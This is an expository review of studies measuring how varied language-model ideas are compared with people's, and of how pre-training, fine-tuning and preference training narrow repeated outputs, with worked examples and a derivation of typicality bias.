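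The baseline, which is the typical score for different ideas, also varies widely between prompts, from 0.26 to 0.90 under the clustering method. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would miss a lot of repetition on prompts at the low end and flag answers that share only their subject on prompts at the high end. It is safer to work out a baseline for each prompt by labelling the pool and averaging the cosine over pairs with different labels, although a user who has those labels could count the ideas directly.

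Counting is usually better than using cosine similarity, which only weakly indicates whether two answers share an idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of labelled answers, a pair that shared an idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair that didn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Embeddings are still useful when there are too many answers to label, or for finding near-duplicates for a person to check.

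Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use the results. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might favour it too. Without human answers to the same prompt, nobody can tell whether a share of 80.5% is unusually high.

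Supporting a claim that models will narrow human expression requires that comparison, because the claim is about what people would otherwise have written. A user who only wants to know whether a new prompt gives more varied ideas than the old one can compare the two pools of ideas directly.

### How wording misleads an embedding

Embeddings cause a more serious problem when the writers being compared have different styles, as the two scores from Deng and colleagues show. The 0.71 for the smart kettlebell and the smart jump rope does not necessarily mean the ideas are repetitive, since Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same score for different ideas answering one prompt. (Scores from different embedding models are not strictly comparable.) The 0.37 for the two suggestions about eating fruit is more troubling, because those ideas are nearly identical yet scored much lower than two different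 pieces of equipment.

Embeddings make a group of people look more varied than it is, because people phrase the same thought in many ways, and make a model's ideas look more alike than they are, because it describes different products in one house style. Comparisons of people with models that use embeddings therefore tend to exaggerate the gap. When Deng and colleagues measured the same ideas both ways, the standardized difference between people and the model was roughly two to three times as large with embeddings as with the other method. The ranking of the conditions they compared did not change, so embeddings may be good enough for deciding which of several prompts gives the most variety, but not for saying by how much.

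### Counting categories instead

Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by sorting each idea into three of 28 categories. An idea for a fitness product gets one of nine industry contexts (such as strength or recovery), one of nine psychological needs (such as fun or convenience) and one of ten product forms (such as an app or a wearable). A portable set of dumbbells for holidays, for example, falls under strength, convenience and traditional equipment.

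To build the scheme, the researchers had a language model describe each idea in detail and then merge the descriptions into 21 broad categories. They revised these by hand, splitting some that mixed two concepts and removing overlaps, to reach the final 28. A second model then sorted every idea into these categories.

Three measures follow from the sorting:

- The number of categories that the pool covers, with a maximum of 28.
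- The number of different combinations of context, need and form, with a maximum of 9 × 9 × 10, or 810.
- The average distance between two ideas, meaning the number of the three dimensions on which they differ, from 0 to 3.

A coaching subscription that tracks a runner's progress and smart equipment that tracks a weightlifter's serve the same need but differ in context and form, so the distance between them is 2. Together they cover five categories (two contexts, two forms and one need) and two combinations of context, form and need.

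On this scale, the smart kettlebell and the smart jump rope would probably have a distance of 1, because the need and the form look the same but one is for strength and the other for endurance. The two suggestions about fruit would probably have a distance of 0. This reverses the embedding's order, and most readers would agree with the new one.

The design also separates variety between sessions from variety within a session. Each session produced ten ideas in sequence. The first idea has no earlier ideas to influence it, so a pool of only first ideas shows how much the sessions differ at the start. To measure variety within a session, Deng and colleagues count how many categories the session has covered after each idea and fit a straight line to the counts. The slope can be at most 3, because each idea can add at most one new context, one new need and one new form. GPT-4o's sessions had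 an average slope of 1.02, so a typical new idea added about one new category and repeated about two from earlier ideas.

The results also show why pools must be the same size to be compared. Random groups of ten GPT-4o sessions, with 100 ideas per group, contained about 40 different combinations on average. All 99 sessions contained 990 ideas but only 89 combinations. The number of combinations per idea fell from 0.40 to 0.09, although the model and the prompt were the same. A small pool will nearly always look more varied than a large one on any measure of this kind, so Deng and colleagues compare groups of equal size.

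Categories have drawbacks that embeddings don't. The scheme applies only to fitness products, so someone studying slogans or plot outlines would have to build another. It is also coarse, so two running apps that both offer encouragement count as the same combination even if one plays music and the other organises races. But readers can see how finely the scheme divides ideas, which they can't with an embedding. A language model also does the sorting, which could bias the results. Deng and colleagues repeated the sorting with a model from a different company and got the same ranking of conditions.

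### Why an originality score is not a measure of variety

An automatic creativity score can't replace these measurements. Scorers are inexpensive to run, but they rate each answer separately, so they can't detect repetition.

In a study by Haase and colleagues, language models listed uses for a plastic bottle. An automatic scorer rated the originality of each use from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each response. They then estimated how much of the variation in these averages came from the choice of model, the choice of prompt and the differences between repeated runs of the same model and prompt. Repeated runs accounted for 10.56% of the variation in originality and 33.70% of the variation in the number of ideas per response. A single run can therefore give a misleading impression of how good a prompt is.

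Those differences in score between runs could arise without any new ideas, because the scorer tended to rate longer descriptions as more original (a correlation of 0.35). The same planter or bird feeder could score higher because one run described it in more words.

The standard deviation of the originality score between runs did not show which models were repeating themselves. With the plain prompt, it was 0.04 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 0.06 for OpenAI's GPT 5.1. Yet Gemma repeated its own earlier phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of GPT 5.1's ideas were unique strings of text.

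Haase and colleagues counted only exact matches as repeats, ignoring capital letters and final punctuation, so "Cut it into a plant pot" and "turn it into a planter" would count as two unique ideas. GPT 5.1 produced about 150,000 entries over the whole experiment, and there are probably far fewer different uses for a plastic bottle. The 64% for Gemma is therefore best read as a minimum for how much it repeated itself, and the 99.5% for GPT 5.1 as a maximum for how much its ideas differed.

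## Comparing a model with a group of people

A company that wants a hundred ideas can ask a hundred people for one each or draw a hundred samples from a model. The samples all come from the same weights, while the people have had different jobs, hobbies and upbringings. Several research teams have compared how varied the two sets of ideas are.

### Why a hundred samples are not a hundred people

Deng and colleagues trace the difference to knowledge partitioning, which means that each person knows a different small part of what people collectively know. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that plans routes around seasonal migration. A software engineer who prefers to sit down might propose an app that turns workouts into a game. Their ideas differ because they start from different memories, even if neither is especially creative or trying to be different.

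A model has learned from text by both kinds of people and could produce either idea. But every new session starts with the same probabilities, and none is limited to knowledge about birds. Deng and colleagues argue that training merges everyone's knowledge into a single distribution, so samples reflect its central tendencies.

But merging cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose 1% of people would suggest the migration app first. A model that exactly reproduced the population's average would also suggest it first in 1% of sessions, and its first ideas would be as varied as those of randomly chosen strangers. If a model's first ideas are less varied than that, its probabilities must be more concentrated than the population's average. Deng and colleagues also point to post-training, which could have that effect.

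The other mechanism is fixation, in which later ideas stay close to earlier ones. People are prone to it too. Deng and colleagues cite experiments in which product developers who had seen examples of existing products came up with fewer ideas, and less novel ones. They also cite a study of an online suggestion site, where people whose earlier ideas had succeeded later proposed less diverse ones.

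Partitioning affects how much the first ideas differ between sessions, and fixation affects how varied the later ideas are within each session. If a model had perfectly averaged knowledge and no fixation, ten ideas from one session would be as varied as the first ideas of ten strangers.

### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

Deng and colleagues measured both effects in their Study 1. They recruited 121 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and kept the 99 who had spent no more than a tenth of the session on other screens. Each person entered ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time, and could look back at the earlier ones.

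The researchers then ran 99 sessions of GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.0, with no persona. Each session received nearly the same instructions and also produced ten ideas one at a time, with its earlier ideas in view. A language model sorted all the ideas into the 28 categories of context, need and form.

| Measure | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **All 99 ideators, 990 ideas** | | |
| Categories covered, out of 28 | 28 | 23 |
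| Combinations of context, need and form | 208 | 89 |
| **Groups of ten, 100 ideas** | | |
| Categories covered | 26.3 | 18.8 |
| Combinations | 59.2 | 39.5 |
| Average distance between ideas, out of 3 | 2.40 | 2.05 |
| **Groups of ten, first ideas only** | | |
| Categories covered | 14.3 | 8.7 |
| Combinations, out of 10 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Average distance between ideas, out of 3 | 2.39 | 1.55 |
| **Within one session** | | |
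| New categories per additional idea | 1.020 | 1.023 |

The gap appears in the first ideas, before fixation can have any effect. Ten people typically opened with nine different combinations, compared with six for ten sessions of the model.

After that, people and the model added new categories at nearly the same rate. A category counts as new if it has not appeared earlier in that session, even if every other session has used it. Because the model's sessions all start with much the same ideas, 99 of them can each look as broad as one person but together produce fewer than half as many combinations as the people did.

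The model is most repetitive at the start of a session. Its first ideas were much closer together than its ideas in general (distances of 1.55 and 2.05 in the table), while people's first ideas were about as far apart as their ideas in general (2.39 and 2.40).

Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o invented products for college students. The average cosine similarity between ideas was 0.23 for people, 0.32 for GPT-4o's ideas from long lists, and 0.55 when GPT-4o produced each idea in a separate session. Asking for one idea in each of a hundred sessions gave less variety than asking for lists, even though it seems closest to asking a hundred people.

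The fitness data can also be used to estimate roughly how many people the model could replace. On average, ten people covered 59 combinations and 99 people covered 208, with each extra person adding fewer new ones than the person before. The model covered 89 combinations across all 99 sessions, which is as many as somewhere between 15 and 28 people would cover. This estimate applies to one model and one task, and it doesn't measure the quality of the ideas.

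The averages for groups of ten come from 100 random draws out of the same 99 ideators. These groups overlap, so the very small p-values that Deng and colleagues report are little help in judging how the results would change with a different 99 people. The gap is large, though. The averages were almost 20 combinations apart, while the standard deviation between groups was 4.5 for people and 3.2 for the model. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but two newer ones covered even fewer combinations.

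A model may give a below-average answer to a prompt in one session and an original one in the next. But when Haase and colleagues collected uses for a plastic bottle from models, repeated runs accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in originality scores, compared with 41% for the choice of model and 36% for the choice of prompt. Someone who treats a hundred runs as a hundred contributors is therefore relying on the smallest of these three sources of variation.

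### Do different models behave like different people?

If one model behaves like a single crowd member with many copies, a natural remedy is to ask models from several companies. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested whether a group of models gives answers as varied as a group of people does. They gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and to 102 people recruited through Prolific:

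- The Alternative Uses Test asks for up to ten uses for an everyday object. The objects were a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants.
- Forward Flow supplies a starting word, such as "snow" or "toaster", and asks for a chain of about 20 words in which each follows from the last.
- The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible.

Models from the same company may be alike because they share data and methods, so the main comparison used one model from each of seven developers. The researchers joined each participant's answers to a prompt into one text and turned it into an embedding. They then computed the distance between each pair of participants as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A larger distance means more varied answers.

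They also report an effect size, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

Scores for individual originality did not follow this pattern. The models scored slightly higher than people on alternative uses, clearly higher on unrelated words and lower on word chains. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that models beat the average person on tests of this kind in most independent comparisons. A model can therefore do well on a creativity test while giving much the same answers as other models.

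The results for models depend on a small sample, because seven models form only 21 pairs, while 102 people form 5,151. They also show only how alike different models' answers are, not how alike one model's repeated answers are. Repeated answers from one model are probably even more alike, since Schaeffer and colleagues found less spread within a model than in a pool from many models. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, for example, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) found the word "ocean" in over 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's lists on the unrelated-words test.

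Wenger and Kenett then looked for other explanations of the gap. Given their first prompt for alternative uses, the models had written longer phrases than people did, and longer texts may look more alike. They reworded the prompt until the lengths roughly matched, which raised the distance between models only from 0.427 to 0.459.

A stricter check kept only the one-word answers from both groups. The distance was then 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, and the effect size fell from 2.2 to 1.1. *We're Different, We're the Same* presents this as confirmation that the gap is one of substance. That is fair, since 1.1 is still a large effect. But the difference between the averages also halved, from 0.28 to 0.14, so the form of the answers may account for a good part of the original figure. (One-word answers are also a particular subset, and the rest might behave differently.)

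Using models from different companies made surprisingly little difference. Five versions of Meta's Llama had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the unrelated models. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Instructions to be creative helped more than the researchers' summary suggests. Telling the models to show imaginative, outside-the-box thinking raised the distance on alternative uses from 0.459 to 0.503. Asking for novel, original and bold answers and promising $200 for the highest score raised it to 0.576, which closes about two-fifths of the gap with people. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal raised it from 0.459 to 0.492, so part of the gain may come simply from changing the prompt.

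For the journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), Wenger and Kenett also raised the temperature. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that the answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish that no longer met the tests' requirements. Deng and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o. A temperature of 1.5 raised the number of combinations from 89 to 97, still less than half the number people reached, and at 2.0 the text was often too garbled to categorise.

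### Product ideas from students, and three earlier datasets

Short creativity tests are quite different from what a company would ask for. In Study 2a, Terwiesch and colleagues used ideas for physical products that college students could buy for $50 or less. The researchers randomly selected 200 human ideas from several hundred by 50 MBA students who took a product design course in 2021. GPT-4 generated another 200. For half of these, the prompt included six ideas that earlier students had rated highly.

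The average cosine similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas, 0.41 among GPT-4's ideas without examples and 0.43 among its ideas with examples. The examples made the ideas slightly more alike and raised their quality ratings a little, though the increase in ratings was not statistically significant.

Here the model wrote ten ideas at a time in a continuing session. It could see its earlier ideas, at first in full and later as summaries, and was told not to repeat them. The comparison is therefore between 50 people, with about four ideas each, and a model working through one long list. The result is better evidence of variety within a session than of variety across a hundred fresh sessions. The later test, with one idea per session, suggests that fresh sessions would have produced more repetition.

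The greater variety of the students' ideas was not especially valuable. Each additional 0.1 of distance between a student's idea and the nearest GPT-4 idea went with a drop of about three percentage points in customers' purchase intent, and customers did not rate the more distant ideas as more novel. When the researchers split all 400 ideas at the median for quality and for novelty, the students and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas that were high on both. GPT-4 had more ideas than the students that were high only in quality, and fewer that were high only in novelty.

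That is a reason not to treat the diversity gap as a direct measure of lost value, at least when the aim is to find a product that sells. A company would have more reason to treat it that way if it wanted to cover the whole field or expected customers to misjudge unfamiliar products in a survey.

For Study 2b, the researchers applied the same measure to data from three earlier studies by other teams. One was about business ideas for a circular economy, in which companies reuse materials instead of discarding them, and supplied separate datasets for problems and solutions. In another, 151 American adults and GPT-4 listed the consequences of hypothetical events. The oldest compared 42 Dutch students with GPT-3 on finding alternative uses for objects.

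| Task | Similarity of people's ideas | Similarity of model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Products for college students | 0.22 | 0.41–0.43 |
| Circular economy, problems | 0.25 | 0.45–0.64 |
| Circular economy, solutions | 0.38 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Consequences of hypothetical events | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Alternative uses (GPT-3) | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The ranges cover different ways of prompting the model. The model's ideas were more alike than people's in every row, and two other measures of diversity gave the same result in all 32 comparisons. Across the five datasets, the estimated increase in similarity was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.14.

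The direction of the difference is therefore consistent, but effect sizes ranged from 0.38 for GPT-3 to 5.5 in one of the circular-economy conditions. Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that the gap is wider on complex, open-ended tasks because there are more possible solutions to miss. The data fit that explanation, but GPT-3 was also the only model of its generation in the set and had one of the simplest tasks, so its smaller effect could be due to the task, the model or both.

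### Whether people and models did the same task

Deng and colleagues complain that earlier studies often gave the model help that people never received. Their own instructions were closely matched, but people and models may still interpret the same words differently. Two participants suggested eating more fruit, which is not a fitness product. Answers like that can make a pool more varied without being useful to the company, and nobody rated the quality of the ideas in this study. Some of the 208 combinations may come from people who misunderstood the question or didn't care much about it.

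The instructions for people and models matched less closely in Wenger and Kenett's test of alternative uses, which asked people for "creative uses" but models only for "uses". The models given an extra instruction to be creative are therefore a fairer comparison. Their distances of 0.503 and 0.576 are still well below the 0.738 for people, but the gap is smaller than in the headline result.

In Study 2a, the mismatch should instead have made the model's pool of ideas more varied than the students', because GPT-4 had instructions to avoid its earlier ideas, whereas the students worked without knowing what their classmates had proposed. The model's pool was still less varied.

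### Recruits who secretly use AI

People who take paid online studies can paste the questions into a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned their human pilot because they suspected participants were doing this. Deng and colleagues' filter would catch someone who switched to another window for long, but not someone who used a phone. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 recruits for finishing in under five minutes or failing attention checks, and acknowledge that some of the rest may have had help.

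Such cheating would make the human answers more like a model's and more like one another. That would make the measured gap smaller, so cheating cannot explain why the people's answers were more varied.

Wenger and Kenett compared their recruits with people who had taken the same tests in person around 2022 or earlier, before chatbots were common. The recruits' answers were slightly more varied on word chains and unrelated words and slightly less varied on alternative uses, so they show no sign of widespread copying from a model. The MBA students' ideas date from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

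### How much of the gap is wording

Embeddings reflect wording as well as ideas. To test how much this mattered, Terwiesch and colleagues told another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rewrite all 400 product ideas in the same neutral catalogue style, keeping the content and adding no features. The gap in similarity shrank from 0.193 to 0.154 for ideas written without examples and from 0.207 to 0.186 for ideas written with them, so 80% to 90% of it remained.

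This is good evidence that most of the gap in that study came from the products themselves. The evidence is weaker if the rewriting left differences in style or added or removed ideas, and a model may make an unusual detail more ordinary even when told to keep it.

The fitness study's results are more mixed. Deng and colleagues found a standardized gap of 16.4 between people and GPT-4o when they used embeddings to measure each idea's similarity to the average of the rest. Their category measures gave gaps of 5.0 to 6.8, but a second embedding measure, the percentage of distinct concepts, gave a gap of only 4.6. Whether embeddings exaggerate the gap therefore depends on how the researcher uses them. The 16.4 is also partly due to how little the model's score varied from group to group, since a standardized gap grows when the standard deviation shrinks.

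No measure reversed the result. Even when measured without embeddings, people covered more than twice as many combinations as the model. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

### Which people

The human samples were not very broad. The MBA students had all passed the same selective admissions process at one American university and taken the same course. Wenger and Kenett's participants were all fluent in English, and three-quarters were 44 or younger. A wider sample would probably give more varied answers, which would increase the measured gap.

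A company, however, usually chooses between a model and its own staff, rather than a random sample of strangers. Its staff may have similar training and have spent years discussing the same products. Their knowledge overlaps more than that of 99 people from Prolific, so their ideas might exceed the model's in variety by less. Of these samples, the MBA students are the most like a company's staff, and their ideas were still clearly more varied than GPT-4's.

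The comparisons support asking different people separately and pooling what they write. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* quotes Wenger's advice to "bring together a diverse group of people to brainstorm" when originality is the goal, but the people in her study answered alone, as did those in the fitness study. When people work together, one person's first idea can influence everyone else's. In the experiment by Girotra and colleagues, groups whose members first worked alone produced more than twice as many ideas as teams that worked together throughout.

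## Why repeated samples converge

If a model simply reflected everyone's writing, its answers across sessions would vary as much as answers from different people, so something must concentrate its probabilities on a few answers. Newer experiments suggest that much of this narrowing happens before preference training, in which people's choices between answers shape the model, and that even base models produce some answers far more often than others. For several years, researchers had mostly attributed the narrowing to preference training.

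### What each stage could contribute

In pre-training, a network predicts each token of a text and receives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so a perfect predictor would preserve the text's full variety. But the prompt determines which part of the pooled writing the model imitates, and text that follows a line of verse differs from text that follows a cheerful offer of help. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues from small artificial tasks that learning to predict one token at a time is short-sighted, and that methods which learn several tokens together produce more diverse and original output.

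Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same penalty to example requests and answers, so the model moves toward whatever variety the examples have. If one or two other models wrote the examples, the model would pick up their habits. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow answers. Whether answers become more or less varied depends on the model and the dataset, and some models' answers are more varied than the data they are supposed to match.

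Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In their standard forms, neither method rewards an answer for differing from the model's other answers to the same prompt. Deng and colleagues add that developers combine many raters' choices into one signal, which loses the differences between raters.

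Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems such as those in mathematics. This favours the route that most reliably leads to the right answer. It should have less effect on metaphors or product ideas, which no program can mark as correct.

### Preference training as the first suspect

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that RLHF makes repeated answers more alike, reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, then drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT alone, both in wording and in embedding similarity. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another,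 showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, although the researchers suspected that their measures worked badly on long answers. They did not test the base model, so they could not tell how much variety SFT had already removed.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base models of Llama 3.1 in two sizes with post-trained versions of the same models. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models spread their answers fairly evenly, while the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7.

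They also had the models play hide-and-seek against an opponent with access to their probabilities. The score was the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, and a perfectly random player would get about 71. The larger base model scored 51, and the version with full post-training under Tülu 3, an open recipe, scored −34. Human judges found the base models' poems the most original, while post-training seemed to make poems more pleasant.

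The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports a similar pattern for tasks such as matching words with colours, where models trained on preferences had less conceptual diversity than base or instruction-tuned ones.

But West and Potts's results suggest that earlier stages of training also contribute. The base models also chose 7 most often, though by a smaller margin, and people asked for a random number share that bias. In hide-and-seek, the larger model's score fell from 51 to 6 after SFT, then to −30 after DPO, so more than half of the decline came before preference training.

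### Typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a reason why preference training would narrow a model's answers even if it worked perfectly. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters choose the more typical of two equally good answers, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, the model learns to give typical answers.

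To test for it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and helpfulness, choosing pairs whose two answers had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. That answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. In four other preference datasets, the more probable answer was preferred 54% to 62% of the time, though in one of them the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

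This is good evidence that more typical answers tend to get higher ratings, but weaker evidence of a bias. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a clear answer may be both more probable and actually more helpful.

### Deriving the sharper distribution

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) its probability after training. Zhang and colleagues split the reward into the answer's true usefulness, *u*, and a bonus for typicality with strength α:

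*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α ln *p*(*y*)

Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is the sum over all answers of

*q*(*y*) × [*r*(*y*) − β ln(*q*(*y*) ÷ *p*(*y*))]

The probabilities *q*(*y*) must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so the derivative with respect to *q*(*y*) is the same for every answer:

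*r*(*y*) − β ln(*q*(*y*) ÷ *p*(*y*)) − β = constant

Solving for *q*(*y*) gives

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Substituting the two parts of the reward turns the typicality bonus into a power of *p*:

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*u*(*y*) ÷ β)

When answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Among those answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the starting probabilities raised to a power, which is above 1 whenever raters favour typical text.

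Suppose α equals β, so the power is 2, and three equally good metaphors start with these probabilities:

| Metaphor | Before | Squared | After, dividing by 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Thief | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Candle | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The ranking stays the same, but the effective number of ideas falls from 2.8 to 2.3. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 does the same arithmetic on single tokens. Here it applies to whole answers, and training builds it into the weights. (The table treats each metaphor as a single text. The result also holds if each has the same number of equally likely wordings.)

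### How strong the effect is

Nobody has measured the power for a real model. For HelpSteer, Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. Their estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the total for the whole answer, so α must first be divided by the answer's length. With an α of 0.57 and a penalty weight of 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the power is then about 1.6 for a 20-token answer and 1.1 for a 100-token answer, compared with about 12 without the division. Typicality bias could therefore matter a good deal for one-line metaphors but little for long stories.

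The same formula shows that preference training can narrow answers without any typicality bias. In reward models, the difference in reward between two answers is usually the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the river to the candle, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so at the optimum the model would favour the river by 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With a β of 0.05, that is more than 3,000 to 1. Training may stop far short of the optimum, but a modest majority among raters can clearly lead the model to give the same answer almost every time.

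When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, the summaries of each post became less varied. The formula implies the opposite, since a heavier penalty should keep the model closer to its starting point and so preserve more variety. This result suggests that the formula omits something important about training in practice, though it doesn't refute the derivation, which describes the optimum and not the path that training takes.

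Zhang and colleagues' own measurements also show that preference training can explain only part of the convergence. They asked versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from successive stages of training to continue poems. Diversity, measured as 1 minus the average cosine similarity, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. DPO roughly halved the remaining diversity, but about 70% of the total loss occurred during SFT.

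### Similarity after the first fine-tuning stage

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked more closely at this earlier stage. They tested Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, two model families whose developers release a version from each training stage, on the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind*. As in that study, they drew 50 answers per query and computed the mean pairwise cosine similarity.

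| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and that later training stages add only modestly to it. The queries with the most similar answers after SFT were nearly the same as those with the most similar answers at the end of training.

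The conclusion holds better for OLMo than for Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas answering the same prompt typically score about 0.70 for similarity. The smaller Tülu model's average is barely above that after SFT, and most of its rise above 0.70 comes with DPO. This comparison is rough because baselines vary a lot between prompts, but it suggests that preference training matters more for Tülu than the researchers' summary implies. The table also leaves out the base models, which don't reliably answer chat questions, so readers can't tell from it whether SFT made the answers similar or they were already similar before it.

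In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the model at each training stage with the base model. They followed the 7B OLMo 3 model along three lines of training, drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average embedding distance between answers. The figures below give diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line of training | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
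|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct go through the same stages but lose diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Think's SFT examples were about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and regained a median of 40% of that loss. SFT can therefore reduce diversity or restore some of it, which is consistent with *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

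Reasoning before answering did not cause the answers to converge. When the researchers made the Think models skip it, accuracy dropped on hard tasks, but on almost every task the final answers were no more varied.

RL-Zero's 93% may understate how much reinforcement learning can reduce diversity. On stories, RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but a language model judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Its training had no reward for creative writing, so its stories hardly changed. A reward for good stories might well have made them less varied.

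### How much of the lost variety was worth having

Base models make many different mistakes, which make their answers more varied. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct answers only. On one set of programming problems, 38% of the loss of diversity remained, so most of the loss came from removing wrong answers. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a specific format, 83% remained.

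Lake and colleagues argue that diversity appears to drop after post-training mostly because the model leaves out irrelevant or unhelpful content and writes longer answers that each combine information from several of the base model's answers. This explanation suits factual questions better than stories, because a single story cannot contain the plots of several others.

In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as about 6.9 entirely dissimilar ones, by an embedding-based measure. For the Think and Instruct models, the figure was about 2.6. A judge preferred these two models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so post-training benefits a reader who sees one story but gives less variety to a reader who wants 16 different ones. However, the wording of the Think model's stories became more varied over the same training.

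### Teaching a format, then adding one metaphor

To test whether SFT creates favourites or reveals existing ones, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B Llama 3.1 base model themselves. They used 950 general examples, none of which asked for a metaphor, and added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of the 30 was about the test topics of time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100 metaphors on each test topic.

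For most topics, the model used one image clearly more often than any other, although none of these images appeared in the fine-tuning data. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Hope had no dominant image. On average, the most common image for a topic made up 39% of the answers.

Next, the researchers added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data and fine-tuned the base model again. They did this separately for images of different popularity:

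- If the added metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic.
- If it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%.
- If it used an implausible image from food, such as time as a sandwich or doubt as old sushi, the model did not pick it up.

Fortier and colleagues tested the model after 14 passes through the data, so it had seen each "single" example 14 times. They trained only a small set of added weights in these runs, but training all the weights gave similar results, with no food images at all.

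SFT can introduce a preference, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only reveal and amplify one. In their next test, they repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data, and the model learned it after five to seven copies. Seven copies are about 0.7% of a dataset of roughly a thousand examples, and the same share of the Think model's 2.3 million examples would be about 16,000. Nobody knows whether the share or the number of copies matters more, but a large dataset written by two models could easily repeat the images those models use most that often.

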